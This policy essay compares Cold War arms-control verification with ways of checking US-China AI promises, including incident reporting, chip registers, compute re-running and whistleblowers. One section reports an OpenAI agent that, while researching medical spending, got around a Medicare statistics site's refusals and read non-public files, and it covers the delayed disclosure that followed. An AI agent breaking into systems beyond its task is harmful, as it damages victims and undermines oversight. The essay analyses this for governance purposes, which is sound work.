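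Official sources give different figures for the number of INF Treaty inspections. *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), which contains Ambassador Steven Steiner's speech at the closing ceremony, gives 540 by the United States and 311 by the other parties. A State Department fact sheet from five days earlier gives 851 and 540, respectively. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, the fact sheet probably lists the total as the American share.

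The treaty's ban was permanent, but its inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. After that, the parties relied on satellites and other national means of monitoring. According to American intelligence, Russia had begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a statement from November 2018, describes how Russia tested it. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

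American officials had concerns about Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty by 2008, raised them with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia deployed the disputed missile around December 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Moscow denied the violation throughout. In January 2019 it showed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a canister doesn't show how far a missile can fly. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019. The Russian foreign ministry said Washington had invented the violations because it "wanted to free itself from the existing restrictions", Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported.

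The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the end of inspections left the treaty vulnerable. That is plausible, but inspectors visiting the old declared sites might have missed a new missile that Russia tested alongside permitted ones. National means detected the missile about eight years before it was deployed. In 2017 the American defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the breach gave Russia no "significant military advantage". The treaty therefore collapsed even though verification had arguably passed Nitze's test.

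Outsiders had less information than the two governments. When the United States made its accusation in 2014, it did not name the missile or give evidence, and it did not publish the missile's Russian designation until late 2017. For three years, people without a security clearance had to weigh an unsupported American claim against a Russian denial.

Deciding how to respond to the violation was harder than detecting it. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2010, George Perkovich and James Acton had already argued that enforcement was a bigger challenge than verification. A paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on breaches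 because it wants to protect the arms control process. The six years between the first suspicions and the public accusation are consistent with that claim, but the American withdrawal is not.

### New START

The New START treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed 18 inspections a year and required the two countries to exchange data every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. They carried out more than 300 inspections and sent each other thousands of notifications, which gave each government a detailed and regularly checked picture of the other's arsenal.

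Verification under the New START nuclear treaty ended before the treaty's limits did. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. On 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty but said it would respect the numerical limits.

American assessments then became vaguer. The government's 2024 compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Satellite images show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. A small excess hardly matters when each side has well over a thousand warheads, so verification may still have been effective in Nitze's sense, even though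 it could no longer establish whether Russia was complying.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia was observing the limits "for now", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The next day he said this depended on American conduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking and work on a successor.

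After the expiry, the only commitment left was one government's conditional promise about warheads that the other could no longer count. That is weaker than the parallel statements of 1977, which both governments made and which covered launchers visible to satellites.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

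The Soviet government joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the programme ran under Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies didn't believe them, but some respected Western scientists found the story plausible, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could test it.

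A defector did far more than satellites to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. American and British teams visited several sites in January 1991. In 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. Russia later agreed to further visits, but disputes over access to military laboratories stalled the effort in the mid-1990s.

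Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War. The full extent came out after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel, which did more to expose the programme than routine inspections had. Biological weapons work is easy to hide because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a useful quantity fits in an ordinary building.

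From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets. Critics suspected that Washington simply disliked the constraint. Even so, its stated objections could both be true, in which case visits would reveal sensitive information without detecting violations.

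### Syria's declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed the last of them. For declared weapons, this is perhaps the most complete success in disarmament.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By late June 2014, all the declared chemicals had left the country, even though it was in the middle of a civil war. At that point, almost every statistic an outsider could have checked suggested full compliance.

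On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, which Syria denied. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. OPCW investigators also blamed Syrian forces for several attacks with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria could possess legally. In April 2021, four years after Khan Shaykhun, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had imposed that penalty.

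OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria had declared. News reports that described this as the end of the country's chemical weapons went beyond what anyone had checked. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites besides those Syria had declared might have been connected with chemical weapons. If even a tenth of them were, the inspectors' list was badly incomplete.

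The inspections still removed some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that the Syrian army, or the jihadist groups that overran some of its bases, might have used. They were therefore effective, in the sense used earlier, even though they could not establish compliance.

### Why many agreements never happen

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments refuse to give inspectors unlimited access, even though it would help them find hidden sites. Inspectors who check that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how thick its doors are and when the guards change, and their government could use this information in an attack. An agreement is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

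The following example applies their model to invented numbers, without the discount for future years. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 2 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of success each year, and success is worth 50. The expected gain from a year of cheating is 0.2 × 50 − 2, or 8. The agreement is worth 20 to the cheating state. The state loses that if monitors catch it, or if it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapon. If monitors have a 25 per cent chance of detecting a programme that hasn't yet succeeded, the chance of losing the 20 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 per cent. The expected loss is therefore also 8, so a detection chance above 25 per cent deters cheating.

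If the programme has a 40 per cent chance of success each year, the gain from cheating rises to 18, and the monitors must detect about 83 per cent of cheating. If monitoring good enough to detect more than 60 per cent would also reveal how to defeat the inspected state, the two governments can agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one, even though both governments would be better off with limits on each weapon.

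Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which were huge, took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Britain opposed the inspections such limits would have required, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promises to protect it.

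In Iraq before the 2003 war, the office that had hidden Saddam's weapons programmes also organised his personal security, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it still blocked inspections of the palaces. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

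Their example of a solution is the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The negotiators settled for much narrower access, including a sensor at a single Soviet factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. In the invented example, this would correspond to raising the safe level of detection from 60 to 90 per cent. War on the Rocks has applied the same argument to AI, whose capabilities are harder to photograph than missiles.

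### Other explanations for the missing agreements

Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials said about inspections, but a government that simply wanted the weapons would also say that inspections endangered its security. Their own INF evidence supports some suspicion of such claims. Soviet political leaders eventually concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and then saw less danger in them. Since leaders could reassess the trade-off between inspections and security within a few years, it is partly political.

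Governments may also negotiate for reasons that have little to do with stopping an arms race cheaply. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), argues that governments have pursued agreements for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability, and that Richard Nixon's government combined these aims in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron, in *What History Can Teach* (2020), describes Cold War arms control as one way the two superpowers defended their joint dominance against challengers. On these accounts, some agreements were never made because one side expected to win the race. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government expecting to win should prefer to get the same result without paying for the weapons. Their reply is fair in theory, but it assumes that the two sides agree about who would win.

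The Biological Weapons Convention and the Moscow Treaty are hard for the theory to explain because governments signed both without the means to check either. In 2002 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that verification was unnecessary because the Moscow Treaty only recorded reductions each side already intended to make. Nixon had likewise renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. Both agreements were shallow for the United States, as Downs and his colleagues use the term. The biological convention would have been a deep one for the Soviet Union, which cheated on a huge scale. The theory therefore does better at explaining which promises restrain a reluctant government than which ones governments sign.

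Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that arming better inspection methods would have prevented.

### What consent to inspection reveals

An inspection shows what a government was doing at certain places while the inspectors were there. Agreeing to inspections is separate evidence, which bears on the government's intentions. A government that opens a missile factory to its rival reveals information it can't take back, and one planning a large breach at that factory would rather avoid the visit.

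A government's consent to inspection is stronger evidence that its intentions have changed when it consents freely and gives inspectors wide access. In 1993 South Africa announced that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and it invited international inspectors to go almost anywhere they wished. That invitation would have been a large risk if the government had been hiding a seventh weapon. Syria accepted inspectors under threat of American air strikes and wrote the list of sites itself, so its consent was much weaker evidence.

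Refusal is harder to interpret, as American officials learned too late in Iraq. A government may turn inspectors away because it is cheating, or because it fears what they will tell an enemy. The details of the refusal can help distinguish these motives. If a government rejects intrusive visits but offers a sensor, a neutral inspector or access to less sensitive buildings, it probably has secrets to protect other than a breach. A neutral inspector works only if both sides trust it, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections made that trust harder to earn. A government that rejects every method, including those that would reveal almost nothing beyond whether it is complying, deserves more suspicion.

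A government that sincerely consents to verification can later change its mind. Soviet and then Russian officers admitted American inspectors for 13 years under the INF Treaty, but within a few years of the last visit, according to the United States, their government was building a banned missile. Russia suspended New START after it had been in force for more than a decade. Both treaties also allowed either party to withdraw, in the INF case with six months' notice, because no great power would have signed otherwise.

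A government's refusal to allow inspections can be an early sign that it is losing interest in a treaty. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume New START inspections that the pandemic had interrupted, Russia declared its sites temporarily off limits, saying that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Six months later, it suspended its participation in the treaty.

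## Which AI promises could be checked

Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up an incident channel. Bessent has also said that he expects them to exchange testing practices, and that humans will stay involved in major military decisions. Nothing the two governments have promised would require them to let each other's inspectors into AI data centres, so they have not yet had to decide whether to do so. Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns limits on training or using powerful models, which the two governments have not promised.

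The table below treats each promise as if the governments had written it down clearly, which is generous. For example, neither government has published any obligation to send anything over the incident channel.

| Promise | What would count as a breach | Trace it would leave | Who could see the trace | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | A government knows of an incident that meets the trigger and sends no message in time | The victim's computer logs and the company's internal records | The victim, the company and perhaps investigators | Incidents nobody detects, and the date the government found out |
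| Exchange testing practices | A government sends nothing, or only what it has already published | Documents, test software and meeting records | Both governments, and outsiders if they publish | Better tests that each side keeps back |
| Keep humans in major military decisions | A major operation begins without human approval | Orders and logs in command systems | That country's own armed forces | Whether the human had time to understand and refuse |
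| Limit training or use of powerful models | A developer exceeds the limit or skips a required test | Chips, buildings, power use, staff and records of computing work | The company, its government, any inspectors and, for large sites, satellites | Small or scattered projects, and what known chips are computing |

### Why a silent channel is hard to interpret

If the incident channel carries no messages in its first year, an outsider could not tell from the silence alone whether no incident was serious enough to report, incidents happened but nobody noticed them, or a government noticed one and kept quiet.

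The silence is more worrying if an outsider should expect more incidents. Suppose that American AI agents cause an average of three reportable incidents a year in China, and that their developers notice half of them and always tell Washington. An honest American government would send an average of 1.5 reports a year. If the incidents are independent, it would still send none in 22 per cent of years (e to the power of −1.5, from the Poisson formula for rare events). A government that conceals everything would never send any. An outsider who began the year 72 per cent confident that Washington would report honestly should therefore be only 36 per cent confident after a year without reports. If such incidents happened only once every five years on average, a year without reports would lower that confidence only to 70 per cent.

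Checking this promise also depends on how the two sides define an incident. The day after the September talks in New York, Bessent said they still had to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who work for no government, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Until they do, nobody can say which failures to report would break the promise.

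Outsiders therefore need information from somebody other than the government that owes the report. The victim is the obvious candidate.

### How Canberra learned of the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It got around the site's refusals and read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

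The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in late September. In November, at a senator's request, a minister presented to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. The dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) imply that the news took 92 days to reach Albanese's office.

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for up to 54 of those days. OpenAI had found it by 12 August, in a review begun after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered 50 petabytes of data, and AI flagged material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

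OpenAI knew for at least another 29 days without telling Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*.

The last nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Australia's AI Safety Institute, its national cyber security coordinator and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

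An official in Canberra would have noticed no difference between early July, when OpenAI didn't know about the breach, and late August, when it knew but said nothing. Only a dated internal record of when OpenAI learned of the breach could show the difference.

A published list of incidents would not have helped. On 16 September OpenAI released a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports that left out the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* offers an innocent explanation, that the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a slower track. Even so, anyone who assumed the six reports were a complete list would have been wrong.

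### What victims can find out for themselves

Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the break-in before OpenAI's email. It could have, because the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back, and logs record that sort of activity. If Services Australia had found the file in June, it could have asked OpenAI or Washington whether the agent was theirs. A false answer, or a refusal to answer, would have been much better evidence of concealment than silence when nobody had asked.

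Victims can also check what a developer tells them. Services Australia confirmed within five days of the email that the weakness OpenAI described was real. Ministers said the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites were "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But a victim's logs may not show that the intruder was an AI agent or whose it was, so identifying it will often depend on the developer's records.

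If victims found enough incidents on their own, outsiders could estimate how many a government fails to report. Suppose Chinese organisations discover 20 break-ins by American agents without any help, and Washington had already reported 12 of them. If those 20 are a fair sample, Washington reports about 60 per cent of incidents. If it has sent 30 reports in all, there have been about 50 incidents. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

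That estimate probably makes Washington look better than it should. Noisy break-ins are easier for both the victim and the developer to notice, so quiet ones will be missing from both lists. The estimate also can't distinguish concealment from ignorance. Investigators would need internal records such as the one from 12 August to do that, and American companies would be very unlikely to give those to Beijing voluntarily.

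OpenAI's reporting seems to have improved after the criticism. It told the government of New South Wales about a later break-in within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*. At the same hearing, Anthropic testified that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That is reassuring if the review was thorough, which only Anthropic knows. In October, OpenAI promised to alert Singapore immediately once it was confident of an incident, but it did not commit to a deadline. A company that is slow to become confident could keep that promise and still repeat the 29-day delay.

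### Exchanging testing practices

The promise on testing is easier for the two governments to check but nearly impossible for anyone else. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in his November speech only that he expected the two sides to share their methods. Failing to meet an expectation is hardly a breach, but each government would at least know what it had received.

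American specialists could also check whether the material China sent was any good. If China sent a test together with the scores of a model that anyone can download, they could run the test on the same model. Matching scores would show that the method was real and the instructions complete. They wouldn't show that Chinese developers use the test on their own unreleased models, or that China hadn't kept a better test to itself.

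The two governments could reasonably withhold some details of their tests. A developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them, and a test for dangerous biological knowledge may itself contain dangerous knowledge. So the governments could share how they design and score a test while keeping the questions secret. Outsiders would have to judge by what the governments published, ideally a joint method with results on a public model.

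### Keeping humans in military decisions

Bessent gave a third wording of the military promise later in the same interview. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A breach of that wording is difficult to imagine, because people order every major operation. The promise would matter more for decisions inside an operation, such as which building to hit, where a machine is most likely to act alone.

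Evidence that a person approved a strike would be in command systems, where logs might record who approved it, when, and what was on the screen. No armed force shows those logs to a rival. Outsiders can look at published doctrine, equipment contracts and weapons displays, but these provide only indirect evidence. If a weapon changes targets faster than a person could read, that suggests nobody approved the change. A commander could still have authorised the whole attack an hour earlier, however, and that might be enough to comply.

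Counting chips won't help much either, since a small AI system is often enough for a narrow military task.

The two armed forces could still make it harder to lie afterwards. Each could keep a log of approvals and regularly give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the log but would stop matching if somebody changed an entry. After a disputed strike, the accused side could disclose the relevant entry and show that nobody had rewritten it. This is only a sketch, and the log could have been false from the start. An armed force would also have to open its records when it had the most reason to keep them secret.

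### Limiting powerful models: where are the chips?

Most proposals for checking limits on AI development start from hardware, because training a very powerful model takes a large number of specialised chips for a long time. In an influential 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking those chips, having them store occasional fingerprints of the model they were training, and checking a sample of the chips against what the developer had declared.

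Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, developed the idea much further. They concentrate on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the developer do the computing work it declared?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs?
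- Are there large data centres that nobody declared?

Good answers to three of these are not enough. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a government that wants to cheat will hide a data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

Inspectors could look for hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory onwards. Each chip would get an identity number, and a register would record who buys it, where it goes and when its owner destroys it. Inspectors would then ask to see a random sample. If many of the sampled chips were missing, somebody might be using them in a hidden data centre. Governments could use existing technology to register new chips. Registering the millions already in use would be harder, because inspectors would have to trace their owners.

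Inspectors can do some checks remotely. In a video walkthrough, an auditor tells somebody with a camera where to go in the data centre and which machines to show. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as relatively established, though relatively invasive. Another method times a chip's reply to work out how far away it could be. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within two milliseconds came from no more than 200 kilometres away. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had demonstrated location software that relies partly on such delays. Timing checks work only if the owner can't copy the key, and they don't reveal what the chip is doing.

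*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that checks built for American export controls could serve as trials for a later treaty. That makes technical sense but may be politically awkward, because the Chinese government has little reason to trust a tool that the United States developed to keep China from getting chips.

Analysts can use satellites to look for the buildings that house AI chips. They compare photographs and infrared images with the declared list, and look for big cooling systems and new power lines. As a rough guide, if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. Ten thousand chips need 15 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes, which is easier to conceal because many ordinary industrial sites use that much. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images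 as a supplement, because a determined government could disguise a site or spread the chips across several.

Once inspectors reach a building, they can count chips, compare identity numbers and check the plans for hidden rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspection can be deployed now, but is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding standard it describes would add destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Its proposers call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

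### What did the chips do?

A data centre full of declared chips could be running a chatbot for schools or training a model that breaks the agreement, and it would look the same from the aisle. Checking the work itself takes several steps:

1. The developer declares its code, its data and how many chips it will use.
2. During training it saves regular snapshots of the model and hands over a fingerprint of each one, so that it can't quietly replace a snapshot later.
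3. Inspectors choose a few intervals between snapshots at random.
4. On a small group of computers that both sides have secured, they load the first snapshot of an interval, run the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next snapshot.
5. They add up the computing that all the declared work should have needed and compare it with measurements of what the chips did.

Re-running a random sample saves a lot of computing, and the arithmetic is the same as for inspecting a random sample of sites. But the results usually match only approximately, because tiny rounding differences build up when many chips work together. Inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch, which a cheat might exploit. A developer might also fabricate records of work it never did, so Baker and colleagues want further tests for forgeries. Researchers have demonstrated re-running on small models, but nobody has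 shown that it would work on a frontier model whose owner was trying to deceive inspectors.

The last step, accounting for all the computing, needs independent measurements, such as power-meter readings. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the measurements are accurate to within 5 per cent. The developer could hide 360,000 chip-hours within that margin of error, the output of 500 chips running all month. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the developer could hide the use of 5,000, enough for a forbidden project of the size that Baker and colleagues want to catch. A margin of error that is tolerable today may therefore be too large later.

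Network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between chips, could narrow the margin. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic and does not cover hidden data centres. Precise monitoring might need a tap or sensor for every chip, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million of one model, the H100, in 2024. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

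The most exact records would come from the chips themselves, which could sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips would withstand an attack by a government. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

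### Asking the staff

Employees are the cheapest source of information. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could see parts of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in private, and be rewarded for reporting a breach. Every employee would have these meetings, so attending one wouldn't mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and check their answers for inconsistencies.

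Large projects have many possible informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one did would be 94 per cent. For a hand-picked team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. Both figures are too high, because employees of the same company under the same government are likely to stay quiet for the same reasons. An engineer in a country that imprisons people for leaking secrets may not trust a promise of protection from the government that is breaking the agreement. The number of possible informants will also fall as AI does more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about the work.

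| Check | Readiness in late 2026 | Cost or preparation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and sample counts | Deployable for new chips | Tracing chips already sold | Chips that never entered the register |
| Remote location checks | Video tours deployable, signal timing demonstrated | Owner's cooperation and a secure key | Location doesn't reveal use |
| Satellite and power data | Deployable | Governments already run satellites | Disguised or scattered sites |
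| On-site inspection | Deployable | Many trained inspectors | No view of the work between visits |
| Re-running computing work | Demonstrated on small models | A computer cluster both sides trust | Forged records |
| Network taps and sensors for verification | Proposed | Possibly millions of devices | Work hidden in the margin of error |
| Certificates from chips | Limited versions demonstrated | $120 billion to replace 4 million chips | Hacked or compromised chips |
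| Interviews and whistleblowers | Deployable | Little technical preparation | Small, loyal or frightened teams |

The table has no field-tested error rates because most of the technical systems don't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds that most specific mechanisms are technologically immature, but argues that several imperfect ones could be effective together.

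Baker and colleagues make a similar case for six "largely independent" layers: chip features, network taps, sensors combined with re-running computations, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently missed half of all breaches, one breach in 64 would escape all six. In practice the layers wouldn't be fully independent, because one government controls the buildings, the power supply and the people. National intelligence depends least on that government's cooperation, but outsiders rarely see the evidence it produces.

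### Is AI harder to check than weapons?

Nobody can count copies of an AI model as inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk, because someone with access to a finished model can copy it in the time it takes to move a large file. Civilian and military users also use the same chips, so finding a data centre doesn't show whether it is for civilian or military use.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain why the second problem is so damaging. They ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors need to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. AI is widespread and its uses are hard to tell apart, which makes the trade-off that Coe and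 Vaynman described for weapons inspections especially severe.

Because models are easy to copy, Shavit in effect proposes counting what is needed to train a new frontier model: scarce chips, a lot of electricity and a building to put them in. This works well for limits on training but much less well for limits on use, because a small organisation can run a copied model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrated on unauthorised development and left unauthorised use for later research. Baker and colleagues think most of their verification layers could not reliably catch small-scale use, which they concede might be dangerous.

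Besides counting chips, inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing, which could expose secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this problem. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Computers that reveal only "pass" or "fail" could come close to that ideal if both sides trust them. Missile inspectors had only a few narrow tools of this kind, so AI may be easier to verify than weapons in this respect.

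### When training needs fewer chips

The hardware argument gets weaker every year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 16,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms and faster chips halve that number each year. After four years it takes 1,000, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their checks for. Governments could lower the threshold, but then inspectors would have to enter universities and ordinary companies, which would cost more and expose more secrets.

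Distributed training, which splits the work among many sites, is much harder to spot from above, because a project that needs 150 megawatts in one place needs only 15 in each of ten places. Records of chip ownership could still reveal the project, because it uses the same total number of chips, and so could whistleblowers, because people have to run all ten sites. If developers could train powerful models on thousands of home computers, tracking specialised chips would no longer help, though Baker and colleagues expect that such a project would need many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

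They accept that no agreement could permanently stop people from reaching a fixed level of capability. Verification could instead cover the most advanced models for a few years at a time, so that governments can understand each new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. This approach suits a promise to test the largest new models before release, but not a permanent ban on models above a fixed capability level, because the number of people able to break the ban would keep growing.

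Timing therefore matters more for chips than it did for missiles. Inspectors would later have to find every chip sold before a register exists, and companies are buying millions a year. The US and Chinese governments could start recording domestic chip sales now, without agreeing on any limit or showing each other the lists.
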